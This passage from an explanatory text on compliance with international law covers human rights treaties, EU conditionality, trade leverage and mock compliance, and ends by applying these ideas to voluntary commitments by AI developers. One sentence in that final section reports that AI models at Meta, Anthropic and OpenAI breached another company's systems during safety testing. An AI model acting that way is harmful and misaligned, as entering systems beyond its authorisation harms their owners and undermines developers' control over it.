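| Chance of success | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.5 → 0.66 | 1.8 → 2.8 | 0.9 → 1.14 |

Ratification pushes the expected value above 2 only in the middle column. People in the autocracy have the most to gain, but the police would break up the campaign. Most people in the democracy already have the right and see little point in marching for it.

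A common objection to domestic explanations is that courts and campaign groups are weakest where governments behave worst. By this reasoning the objection is partly right, since a treaty would do little in the autocracy until something else weakened the regime. Simmons's own results fit this pattern. Using statistical analysis and case studies, she found that ratification led to better practice on average in civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture. The improvement was greatest in the large and varied group of countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies.

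### Why an earlier comparison found the opposite

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) gave a much gloomier picture. Hathaway compared countries that had and had not ratified human rights treaties, using data from 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified generally had better ratings, but after she controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings.

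Signing a treaty probably doesn't make a government torture more people. Hathaway suggested that governments earn credit for ratifying whether or not they change their conduct, which eases the pressure on them to improve. Selection is another possible explanation. In the dispute over Article VIII, well-behaved governments were more likely to join. If governments criticised for abuses ratify human rights treaties to quieten their critics, selection works in the other direction and can make a useful treaty look harmful.

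In her 2010 review, Simmons raises a problem with any comparison of this kind, including her own. Countries that never ratify a treaty may still adopt its rules. Suppose that police torture prisoners in 40 per cent of countries, and that a treaty reduces this to 30 per cent among members and non-members alike. Comparing the two groups would then show no effect, even though the treaty made a large difference in both.

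If a treaty improves conduct only in countries between autocracy and democracy, a study that averages over all countries will find a small effect or none. This may explain some of the difference between Hathaway's results and Simmons's. However, the treaty's effect is also hardest to isolate in these countries. Many are becoming more democratic, and a new democratic government is likely both to sign treaties and to release prisoners, so the statistics support Simmons's account but don't prove it.

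### Voters who find out

Xinyuan Dai, whose work on detecting breaches showed how much it matters who can see them, also has a theory of why governments respond once people know. The theory applies to any treaty that affects voters. As Simmons summarises it, a breach hurts a government politically if many voters want compliance and the treaty's monitoring tells them what the government has done. A treaty body with no power to punish can therefore matter by informing voters, who do have that power.

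Suppose that a clean-air treaty benefits 12 per cent of a country's voters and hurts 8 per cent, who work for the polluters. The workers would notice any new rule at once, so three quarters of them vote on the issue. Only a quarter of the voters who benefit know that the government is breaking the treaty. A government that complies gains 3 per cent of the vote (12 × 0.25) and loses 6 per cent (8 × 0.75), so it breaks the treaty. If yearly reports raise awareness among those who benefit to three quarters, complying gains 9 per cent and still loses 6, so the government complies. In the inequality used earlier to explain compliance, the reports have raised d, the domestic harm from a breach.

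By the same calculation, if only 4 per cent of voters benefited from clean air, informing all of them would not be enough to outweigh the workers. Governments that do not face real elections also have little to fear from informed voters. Dai's theory therefore helps explain why liberal democracies often comply better, but it does not predict that every democracy will.

Tomz's survey experiments test one step in this process. People turned against a policy when they heard that it broke international law. According to Simmons, the results also suggest that people expect more of a government that has made a legal agreement. The effect therefore seems to come from the legal promise as well as from the policy itself.

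But in a survey the interviewer tells people about the breach, and in ordinary life many people never hear about it. Suppose that hearing about a breach raises opposition by 20 percentage points. If a quarter of voters hear about it, opposition across the electorate rises by 5 points. If one in five of these new opponents cares enough to change parties, the government loses 1 per cent of the vote. That could decide a close election, but most governments would accept that loss to keep a policy they valued highly.

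### Persuasion and social learning

Voters and judges influence a government by changing the consequences of a breach, whereas persuasion works by changing what officials want. Scholars who emphasise persuasion accept that governments respond to pressure, but think people can also come to believe in a rule by discussing it.

In *Why Comply?* (2001), Jeffrey Checkel expects argument to work best on officials who face an unfamiliar problem and have few firm beliefs about it. He also expects it to work better when the person making the argument is someone they respect as a member of their own group, and reasons with them in private instead of lecturing them in public. Ukraine in the 1990s met several of these conditions. It was a new state and had to decide who its citizens were and how to treat its minorities. Simmons cites Checkel's finding that European officials and experts changed how Ukraine's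 leaders thought about nationality policy.

Such a change of mind is hard to confirm. Ukraine's leaders also wanted good relations with western Europe, and an official who hopes for a reward has reason to sound convinced. Interviews help if officials describe a change they had no reason to invent, or if they held the new view before any reward was offered. Risse and Börzel judge that persuasion by argument alone is extremely rare, which suggests that few cases would meet either condition.

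Officials may also copy the people around them without examining the arguments. The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this acculturation, in which people adopt the beliefs and behaviour of the surrounding culture. A diplomat who spends years among colleagues from countries without the death penalty may find it embarrassing to defend. The diplomat's conduct begins as induced compliance, because the embarrassment depends on the colleagues' disapproval. It becomes spontaneous only if the new attitude lasts after the diplomat is posted elsewhere.

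### The spiral model

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink combined pressure, argument and habit in a five-phase "spiral model" of how repressive governments change.

1. In the repression phase, a government silences its opponents, and little information leaves the country.
2. Activists get evidence to organisations abroad, which publicise it. The government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it.
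3. As criticism grows, the government makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners. It means these to be cheap, but they give domestic groups room to organise.
4. The government accepts that the rule is valid. It ratifies treaties, changes the law and sets up complaints bodies, a phase called prescriptive status, although abuses may continue.
5. Its officials come to follow the rule as a matter of habit, and courts deal with those who do not.

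Each phase has a different cause. The government makes its early concessions in response to foreign critics, donors or trading partners. Only in the last phase would it continue to comply after they had lost interest. In the middle of the spiral, a government's own statements can also constrain it. A minister who praises human rights to please donors finds it harder to deny that domestic protesters have those rights.

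Many governments stalled between the model's fourth and fifth phases, which was a serious difficulty for the model. They ratified treaties, and some changed their constitutions, but they continued to abuse people. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink gave more attention to this step from commitment to compliance. They named conditions that make it more or less likely, and no longer treated it as the likely result of continued pressure.

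The revised model predicts that democracies will go further towards compliance than autocracies. A government is easier to pressure if it is materially vulnerable, for example because it depends on aid, or socially vulnerable, meaning that it cares about its standing with others. Compliance also depends on control, because some governments do not control all their territory or cannot make local police obey the capital. A rule that a minister can carry out alone, such as abolishing the death penalty, is therefore easier to comply with than one that thousands of officers in distant stations must follow.

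The revision is more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher can use its several mechanisms and conditions to explain almost any outcome afterwards. The model is most useful when it rules something out, for example that pressure on a government will stop abuses by militias it does not control. Such a government needs help before pressure can achieve much.

Simmons puts less weight on outsiders, arguing that local people choose to use a treaty for their own ends and that foreign organisations can help but are not essential. If the spiral model is right, a government that has only reached the stage of tactical concessions will probably slip back when foreign attention fades. On Simmons's view, it may keep improving if lawyers and campaigners at home are already using the treaty.

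### Opponents organise too

Everyone who gains from the existing policy has a reason to resist changing it. The political science blog Duck of Minerva summarises Stephen Chaudoin's formal model of the contest between supporters and opponents of compliance. In the model, an international body announces that a government is breaking its commitments, and each side then decides how much effort to make. The chance of compliance depends on how the two efforts compare.

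A simplified example shows why the balance between supporters and opponents matters. Suppose the chance of compliance equals supporters' share of the two sides' total effort. An announcement increases supporters' effort by half. Opponents may not respond, or they may double their own effort.

| Supporters' and opponents' effort at the start | Chance of compliance at the start | After supporters react | If opponents double their effort |
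|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 93% | 87% |

The announcement helps most when the sides are evenly matched, which is also where a strong reaction does the most damage.

Chaudoin applied the model to Kenya's 2013 election. The International Criminal Court had indicted two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over violence after the 2007 election, in which they had been on opposite sides. They formed an alliance against the Court, and Kenyatta won the presidency. The indictments seem to have reduced his support considerably in regions where he had started with a moderate amount, but made little difference where he was very strong or very weak. So some voters reacted as the domestic theories predict, but the indictments also brought together two rivals who would probably not have cooperated otherwise.

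A blog reader objected that the comparison starts too late. Before a country joins an agreement, the people who benefit from the old policy are often already well organised, while those who would gain from a new one are not. Joining could therefore energise supporters a lot and opponents only a little. The blogger replied that people have no reason to fight as hard as they can for a policy nobody is attacking. Both patterns are plausible, and which one holds probably depends on the issue. An industry that already employs lobbyists may be unable to do much more, whereas voters who had never thought about a foreign court can quickly become hostile to it.

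### When a government reverses course

Internalisation can also fail later, when the government changes. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes a legislative majority, and removing a constitutional right usually takes more. Routines and public opinion have no formal protection, but a new minister cannot abolish them by signing a document. A rule that exists in several of these forms is therefore safer than one that depends on a single decree.

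Changes of government do not always weaken a rule. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture, and Simmons points out that he did not foresee later governments using it to hold him to account. Ratification carried little risk for Pinochet because he controlled the courts, but the convention remained in force after he lost that control.

There is more evidence of reversal now than when Koh was writing. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* argues that the "age of human rights" is over, at least for now. It cites the rising number of authoritarian governments and the decline of the Alien Tort Statute, the law used in Koh's example of successful torture litigation. Democracies with settled laws can change course too. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared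 a Russian attack. Domestic law and habit had made the ban harder to abandon, but did not keep it in place once these governments believed it endangered their countries.

### How to recognise an internalised rule

A ratified treaty, a new statute or a minister's speech shows only that someone has stated the rule. Showing that a country has internalised it requires a case in which officials followed the rule because it was the rule, even though breaking it would have been useful and outsiders were unlikely to notice or punish the breach. Koh's obedient driver on the empty road would pass this test. The evidence is stronger if the officials serve a later government than the one that adopted the rule, because they have no personal stake in it.

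Koh describes one case that comes close. In 1992 the United States was intercepting Haitians on the high seas and sending them home, but it gave a hearing to those who reached its territorial waters. That November, the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and began planning to return the passengers. But the United States had already extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve. Someone pointed a Justice Department official to a 1988 opinion on the subject by the department's Office of Legal Counsel. After consulting government lawyers, the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore.

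No foreign government had threatened anything, and returning the passengers would have fit the policy at the time. The twelve-mile rule changed what officials did. But following it was not yet a reliable habit, because the Coast Guard had begun planning the return before anyone mentioned the opinion.

The same legal office later did the reverse. The United States had ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994 and made torture a crime. After the attacks of September 2001, officials wanted harsher interrogations, and in 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel secretly approved methods that included waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The officials thought they needed a lawyer's approval, which suggests that the ban had some influence on them. But a researcher who checked only for a statute and a legal review would have rated the rule as fully internalised.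 A more informative method is to search the files for cases where lawyers refused something ministers wanted, and then check whether the ministers gave it up.

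## External leverage: penalties, rewards and access

A government that has never internalised a rule may still follow it if an outsider controls something the government needs. This external leverage is the power to change the government's choice by granting or withholding that thing. It works only if the government has few other sources of what it needs and believes that the outsider will carry out its threat or keep its offer. The outsider must also be willing to accept the consequences, such as lost trade, a damaged alliance or the expense of a reward.

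Suppose a country earns 10 a year by selling fish to its neighbours and would gain 4 by exceeding its cod limit. The neighbours threaten to stop buying if it does. If the country thinks there is an even chance that they will, it expects to lose 5 and keeps to the limit. But if another buyer would pay 4 for the same fish, a boycott would cost only 6, so the expected loss falls to 3 and the country overfishes. It would also overfish if it had no other buyer but thought the chance of a boycott was only 30 per cent because its neighbours wanted cheap cod.

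### Penalties, rewards, exclusion and conditional access

A penalty imposes a loss, such as a fine or a new tariff, while a reward provides a gain, such as aid. A group of countries can also deny a country the benefits its members give one another, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-members. Under conditional access, a government or organisation opens its market or membership only to countries that meet its terms.

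Whether a measure works as a reward or a penalty depends on what the target expected. A ministry that expected 10 million euros in aid and receives 5 million will feel punished. Conditional access therefore tends to begin as a reward, and withdrawing it later becomes a possible penalty. A country benefits when it gains tariff-free entry to a large market, but once its factories depend on those exports, losing that access would hurt.

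Many sanctions fail to change the target's policy, even though they can do heavy economic damage. Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimate that United Nations sanctions reduce the target's economic output by 25 per cent and American sanctions by 13 per cent. A leader who expects to lose office by complying may accept the economic damage instead.

Rewards have attracted less study. The legal scholar Anne van Aaken and her co-author Betül Simsek classify them by whether they are part of the treaty's own bargain and whether a state receives them for joining or for complying.

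| | For joining | For complying |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal to the treaty** | Members of the Montreal Protocol could trade the controlled chemicals with one another | A World Health Organization member that lost its vote over unpaid dues regains it by paying |
| **External to the treaty** | A state receives tariff cuts for ratifying a labour convention | The EU opened membership talks with Croatia once it cooperated with the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia |

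An internal reward is usually more predictable because the treaty describes it, but governments can adapt an external reward to a particular case. Whether a reward is internal or external can depend on how the treaty is drafted. For example, Russia's aid for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals was external only because Russia did not qualify for the Montreal Protocol's own fund.

Croatia's reward depended closely on its conduct. The EU planned to open membership talks in March 2005 if Croatia cooperated fully with the tribunal, which was still looking for one indicted general, Ante Gotovina. The talks began only in October, after the tribunal's prosecutor confirmed that Croatia was cooperating. Gotovina was arrested two months later, and Croatia joined the EU in 2013.

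An outsider that offers a reward must pay it when a country complies, but it may never have to carry out a threat that works. If 20 countries each need a payment of 5 a year to comply, persuading them all costs 100 a year. Countries that would have complied anyway may also ask for payment, and a government may misbehave so that others will pay it to stop. Threats have drawbacks too, since the outsider must keep the means to carry them out and may anger the target.

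Rewards have an advantage over penalties in monitoring, because they give a country a reason to produce evidence of its compliance rather than hide evidence of a breach. But the country must trust the outsider to pay. In 1994 the United States promised to help North Korea obtain two nuclear power reactors if it froze its weapons programme. Construction of the first reactor began only in 2002, and North Korea complained that the United States had not kept its promise. By then North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, so each side could accuse the other of a breach.

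### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements with human rights clauses are a test of whether market access can succeed where a human rights treaty alone does not. Some clauses only affirm a principle, while others are enforceable, so a government that abuses people can lose trade benefits or aid. Emilie Hafner-Burton compared the two kinds in 2005, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. Her main measure was a five-level scale of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment.

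After controlling for democracy, income, trade and earlier repression, she found that states in agreements with enforceable clauses were less repressive the following year. A state at the second-worst level was about 6 per cent more likely to improve if it belonged to such an agreement, and 2 per cent less likely to get worse. Human rights treaties and trade agreements with unenforceable clauses had no significant effect. Most countries stayed at the same level from year to year, and those that improved usually moved one step.

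Her cases show how the clauses could work. After Rwandan soldiers violently cleared a refugee camp, the European Commission suspended aid provided under a trade and aid agreement. In 1995 Rwanda's government agreed to prosecute those responsible, and the Commission conditionally resumed payment. In the Comoros and Niger, the threat of suspension after military coups was enough to bring reforms.

The failures also fit the conditions for leverage. Zimbabwe's government preferred to give up the benefits. The governments that could have put pressure on China and Russia lacked the resolve. France weakened European pressure on Rwanda at one stage by continuing to send its own aid, which gave the Rwandan government another source of money.

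The main objection is that governments may accept enforceable clauses only when they already expect to comply. Chile, for example, was a democracy when it accepted such a clause in its agreement with the EU, and neither side had much reason to think the EU would use it. Hafner-Burton considered this problem and found that repressive states were about as likely to join such agreements as others, although democracies were more likely to.

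In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2012) tested the objection with new data on 249 agreements and 174 countries up to 2009. An ordinary statistical comparison gave much the same result as Hafner-Burton's. They then matched each of 1,377 yearly observations of countries with enforceable clauses to an observation of a country without them that was similar in trade, level of democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. After matching, the effect of the clauses was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

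This is strong evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out an effect in particular countries. Matching can also hide part of a real effect. If an agreement makes a country more democratic over several years, comparing it with an equally democratic country leaves that improvement out of the estimate. Some governments may accept a clause because they expect never to breach it, but that does not explain the cases in which the EU suspended benefits and reforms followed. The clauses have probably helped in some cases where the target country badly needed the benefit, but made little difference in most cases.

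### The promise of EU membership

The EU offered the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe one of the largest rewards an outsider has offered, which was membership. Joining would bring them money, access to the EU's market and votes on its future rules. In return, they had to meet standards of democracy and adopt tens of thousands of pages of EU law. Making a benefit depend on compliance is called conditionality.

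Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, used case studies of many policy areas and countries to explain when applicants adopted EU rules. They concluded that external incentives explained adoption best, and that the results varied with how credible the EU's conditions were and how burdensome they were to meet domestically. Before the EU offered membership, countries had adopted its rules only partially and selectively.

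*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017), a later review of the evidence, argues that conditionality is more likely to work when the reward is large and will arrive soon. The conditions should also be clear, because a government that does not know what the EU wants may delay or reform the wrong thing. The drawbacks of complying matter most when a condition threatens a government's hold on power. Requirements for fair elections and independent courts may do this, but product safety rules rarely do.

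The EU needed the applicants less than they needed it, so it could credibly threaten to keep them out. For the same reason, applicants could doubt that it would ever let them in. As talks advanced and the EU spent money preparing a country for membership, its promise to admit that country became more credible and its threat of exclusion became less credible. More recent applicants in the western Balkans and Turkey have had more reason to doubt the promise, because many existing members lost enthusiasm for enlargement.

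Leverage can work even when it does not persuade the government in power. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's undemocratic conduct. Mečiar did not reform, but opposition parties could now argue that he was keeping Slovakia out of the EU, and they formed a government after the 1998 election. Slovakia joined the EU in 2004.

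Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues more generally that the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in the countries of the region that had violated liberal norms. That prospect was not enough in Slovakia, where voters also had to remove the government.

### Leverage and linkage

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish leverage from linkage. They define leverage as a government's vulnerability to Western pressure for democracy. It is low if the country is large, if Western governments want something else from it, or if another power will support it. Linkage is the density of the country's ties to the West through trade, migration, education, media and organisations.

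One study covered 35 regimes, from 1990 to 2008, that held contested elections but abused their power to win them. Nearly all those with dense ties to the West became democratic, including some where conditions at home were unfavourable. Where ties were weak, Western pressure was less consistent and democracy much less common, even if the government depended on aid.

Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi is an example of leverage with little linkage. In November 1991 donors suspended new aid, and the next month Moi's government legalised opposition parties. He then won the 1992 and 1997 elections, which involved violence and misuse of state resources. Donors could easily see whether opposition parties were legal, but ensuring a fair campaign would have required years of close attention.

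Dense ties provide some of this attention. When a government closes a newspaper, journalists and relatives abroad spread the news, foreign politicians come under pressure to respond, and local businesses worry about their foreign partners. Linkage therefore makes a threat more credible and gives more people at home a reason to support compliance. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of geography, because the European countries with the densest ties also had the best chance of joining the EU. The promise of membership may account for part of the difference that Levitsky and Way attribute to linkage.

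### What remained after accession

Once a state joins the EU, it has already received the largest reward, and the EU cannot expel it. *Beyond conditionality* explains that the incentive-based account therefore predicted less outside influence on the new members. The paper found support for this prediction in some areas but not in others.

The new members complied surprisingly well with the EU's market rules. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier compared the average number of reasoned opinions the Commission sent each country per year from 2008 to 2015. Most of the new members received fewer than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. The Commission still had some leverage, because it could take a member to court and ask for fines, but these were small compared with the loss of membership.

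A country can avoid a reasoned opinion by passing the right statute and then neglecting it. Gerda Falkner and colleagues studied EU employment rules in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, and found that many were "dead letters", correct on paper but poorly applied. Labour inspectors and courts often did too little to enforce workers' new rights. Ireland and Italy, both older members, had similar problems. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that Asya Zhelyazkova's research also found that new members did not generally apply EU laws worse than older ones. Poor application was therefore a real problem, but it was not confined to the eastern members that had joined under accession conditions.

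Democratic standards declined more. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary wrote a new constitution, changed the electoral system and weakened the constitutional court. Poland's government, elected in 2015, took control of much of the judiciary. These changes helped the governing parties stay in power, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect governments to lose the most by complying when compliance threatens their hold on power.

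The EU's strongest formal threat, suspending a member's voting rights, was also hard to believe. Article 7 of its treaty allows this only if all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. Each country could block that finding against the other, and neither lost its vote.

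### Money as renewed leverage

The EU then turned to its budget. Since 2021 it has been able to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law put its money at risk. A suspension needs only a qualified majority (55 per cent of the members, representing 65 per cent of the population), so one ally can no longer block it. In December 2022 the members froze about 6.3 billion euros intended for Hungary. The Commission withheld larger sums under other rules until Hungary made its courts more independent and met further conditions.

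Hungary passed judicial reforms in 2023, and that December the European Commission unblocked about 10 billion euros for it, a day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission. Whatever the Commission's motive, the timing shows how an outsider's own needs can weaken its leverage. The EU wanted Hungary's consent on other subjects, so withholding the money had drawbacks for the EU too.

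In Poland, by contrast, the EU rewarded a change of government and a credible intention to reform before the legal changes were complete. From October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined the country 1 million euros a day over a chamber that disciplined judges. The government replaced the chamber with another in 2022, but the Commission did not consider this enough. The governing party lost its majority in the 2023 election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for payments of up to 137 billion euros after the new government presented a plan to restore judicial independence. Poland's president then blocked important parts of the plan.

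Time limits have made the financial threat stronger. Hungary permanently lost about 1 billion euros at the end of 2024 because it had not met the conditions in time. The EU's separate pandemic recovery fund required all members to complete their promised reforms by 31 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed tying rule-of-law conditions more closely to the next long-term budget, and members were negotiating the proposal in 2026. A deadline makes delay expensive, but once it passes, the EU can no longer use the lost money as an incentive.

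Both cases suggest that money can produce specific reforms in a country that depends on it, but neither shows that money alone can make a government give up changes that protect its hold on power, and in Poland it took an election to bring that about.

### Mock compliance

Outsiders often judge compliance by what they can easily observe, which gives the target a reason to concentrate on that. The political economist Andrew Walter calls the result mock compliance, in which a country formally adopts a standard but departs from it in practice. His *Governing Finance* (2008) examines how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997–98, when the IMF, Western governments and investors were pressing the region to reform.

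In banking, for example, a standard may require a bank to report a loan as bad once the borrower is three months late, and to set money aside for the loss. Enforcing this strictly after a crisis could bankrupt the bank and its borrowers. A regulator can adopt the rule, then let the bank extend the loan's deadline so that it no longer counts as late. The written rule satisfies foreign observers, and the bank avoids reporting the loss.

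Walter expects mock compliance when openly refusing would bring heavy penalties, real compliance would be costly for local firms, and outsiders can't easily see what happens in practice. Countries complied more with standards for publishing economic data because a missing figure is easy to notice. Stronger pressure without better monitoring can therefore backfire, because the target may pretend to comply instead of refusing openly.

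Suppose a government would lose 6 by complying, 8 by openly refusing, and 2 by pretending to comply, plus a penalty of 8 if outsiders discover the pretence. If outsiders discover a quarter of pretences, the expected loss from pretending is 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4, so the government pretends. Doubling the loss from refusal to 16 doesn't change its choice if the penalty for pretending stays the same. If outsiders discover three quarters of pretences, the expected loss from pretending rises to 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8, which is more than the 6 it would lose by complying, so the government complies.

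When Mauritania's access to US trade preferences was in doubt, outside pressure changed its laws on labour and slavery much faster than it changed people's lives. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* describes how the government amended its labour code, recognised some trade unions and ratified an international treaty against forced labour. In 1999 President Bill Clinton announced that he intended to restore the preferences. But hereditary slavery continued, and in 2019 the United States withdrew another set of trade benefits because Mauritania had made too little progress against forced labour.

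### Whether leverage helps a rule take root

External leverage can help a country begin to internalise a rule by strengthening the people there who already want it. A minister who favours independent courts can tell reluctant colleagues that the country will lose EU funds without court reform. If the reform passes, the lawyers, officials and firms that come to rely on it may defend it after the original reward has gone.

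Governments sometimes invite outside leverage for this reason. *Changing state structures* explains that a developing country may sign a trade agreement partly to reassure investors, who know that a later government could repeal an ordinary law. The country would also lose export markets if it broke the agreement. West Germany backed the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950 because its leaders wanted to protect new democratic institutions whose support at home was uncertain.

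The opposing view is that leverage makes a rule look foreign and weakens any commitment people already had to it. Psychologists have found that paying people to do something can reduce their own motivation to do it, especially if they feel controlled. A government can also use an outside threat to rally support. In 2017 Orbán's government in Hungary sent voters a questionnaire titled "Let's stop Brussels!" In Kenya, the International Criminal Court's indictments helped unite two former rivals. Once politicians present a rule as a foreign demand, its local supporters may look disloyal.

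Evidence on motivation comes mostly from experiments with individuals, so it may not apply to ministries or countries. National resentment is also not always decisive. Many central European voters wanted EU membership and saw its conditions as part of something they had chosen.

Whether states keep following a rule adopted under outside pressure depends mainly on whether it already had credible supporters at home, and whether they gain enough from it to defend it later. This would explain why the new EU members kept many market rules better than they kept limits on the power of governing parties. The market rules benefited exporters, and local courts could apply them. It is harder to say how much these countries complied because they had come to accept the rules, since EU fines and payments never stopped completely and nobody has observed what they would do without them.

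Tallberg found that the EU got the best results by combining help with penalties. A country with too few trained judges may respond to a deadline by passing a law its courts can't apply, whereas training and money could give it people who can apply the law and have an interest in keeping it.

### Leverage over powerful states

A powerful state is hard to influence because it has other suppliers and customers, and can retaliate. It can also shape a treaty's enforcement rules before the treaty exists. Hovi and Skodvin (2017) argue in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* that the United States favours enforcement when it expects to gain more from changing other countries' conduct than it loses by changing its own. They developed the argument mainly by deduction, and used five treaties and 14 interviews to illustrate it.

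| Treaty | What the United States expected from enforcement | US position on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | It already had similar rules at home, while others would have to change | Support |
| Kyoto Protocol | If it ratified, domestic groups could sue it to comply, so enforcement would mainly affect others | Support, although it never ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | It could veto the harshest measures in the UN Security Council | Support |
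| World Trade Organization | It would have to change too, but expected to gain more from others' compliance | Support |
| International Criminal Court | Its own forces might face prosecution, while most members would change little | Opposition |

The United States missed the 2012 deadline for destroying its stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention and finished only in 2023. Its veto in the UN Security Council protected it from the convention's strongest measures. The other parties did not impose sanctions, but they did ask for extra reports. A weaker state could not have relied on a veto.

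Sovereignty is a serious rival explanation. Nearly all of Hovi and Skodvin's interviewees mentioned it, and some said it could outweigh any practical gain. The United States has not ratified the UN conventions on disability rights or the law of the sea, although its conduct already matches most of their terms and neither treaty punishes breaches with material penalties. Some senators seem to object to outside authority even when accepting it would impose little practical burden. But sovereignty alone does not explain why the United States accepted binding WTO dispute settlement and refused to join the International Criminal Court.

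WTO disputes also show how much an opponent's size matters. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU prepared to tax about 2.2 billion dollars of US exports, including goods from states that were important in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush removed the tariffs that December. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to 21 million dollars a year, but the United States kept the restrictions.

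Smaller states can combine their markets, as EU members do, but then each has an incentive to let the others bear the cost of retaliation. Control of a scarce product can matter more than size, which is the reasoning behind American limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Even when pressure succeeds, a powerful state may respond by attacking the system that permits such pressure. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The body now has no members, so a government that loses a dispute can prevent a final ruling by appealing to it, unless that government has agreed to another form of appeal.

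## Voluntary commitments by AI developers: do the explanations for states carry over?

The United States could paralyse the WTO's appeals body, but an American AI developer cannot stop a court from hearing a case against it. Outsiders could therefore exert far more power over a developer than over a large state.

To apply the same definitions to companies, we have to decide who counts as an outsider. A company's directors, staff and current shareholders are part of it, and its government, courts, customers, suppliers and rivals are outsiders. Compliance is therefore induced when a company obeys a national court, although it is spontaneous when a state obeys its own courts.

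### How a developer differs from a state

Ratifying a treaty usually involves a legislature, and Chayes and Chayes argue that the bargaining beforehand gives officials a stake in the result. A chief executive can sign a pledge without consulting the engineers who must carry it out, so much of Chayes and Chayes's managerial argument about negotiation does not apply to companies. Developers also write many of their own promises, so the terms are likely to match what they already planned to do. The objection that compliance may be high only because commitments require little change is therefore stronger for companies than for states.

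Companies can also leave their commitments more easily than states can leave treaties. A state normally has to give notice, and it loses whatever the treaty gave its members. A company can replace a policy on its website overnight and may lose only some trust. This strengthens the enforcement account, because a penalty for breaking a commitment doesn't deter a company that can rewrite the commitment instead.

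The managerial account's argument about money does not apply to the largest AI developers. Bhutan lacked the staff to report on its waste, but these companies spend billions of dollars a year and can hire whom they like. However, they do not always know how to control what they build. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. More time, research and shared methods could help with that problem, but a fine would not by itself give developers the knowledge to solve it.

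In Simmons's explanation, states comply with human rights treaties they have ratified because citizens use those treaties in court and in campaigns. A developer has no voters, and members of the public can rarely sue it over a promise that was not made to anyone in particular. Its staff are the nearest equivalent to these citizens, because they can resign and are hard to replace. Domestic internalisation can therefore happen in fewer ways in a company than in a democracy.

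Company directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders. They may spend money on safety if they think it serves the business, such as by preventing lawsuits, but a long pause while rivals take the company's customers is harder to defend. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue if the directors neglect that purpose. Investors therefore tend to make a demanding promise harder to keep, which again favours the enforcement account.

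Reputation might matter more for developers than for states, because customers can leave a developer faster than investors can leave a country. But customers notice a slow or expensive model at once and may never learn how well the developer secures it. Downs and Jones doubted that a state's bad reputation in one field spreads to others, and a developer may likewise keep a good reputation for its products after becoming known for breaking promises.

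Competition has the largest effect on how much a developer loses by keeping a promise. Suppose that a developer's reasons to keep a pledge to pause add up to 5 in the inequality used earlier for states. If it is a year ahead of its rivals, it would lose 3 by pausing, so it pauses. If a rival is level with it, customers would move to that rival during a pause, which raises the loss to 9, so the developer continues its work.

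States that share a fish stock face the same temptation, but they can lawfully agree to punish a cheat. Companies that agree to hold back their products, or to shut out a competitor that refuses, risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The enforcement account describes the companies' temptation well, but someone other than their rivals would have to punish a cheat.

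### The chemical industry's earlier promise

Chemical companies made a comparable promise in 1989. Gas from a Union Carbide plant had killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves.

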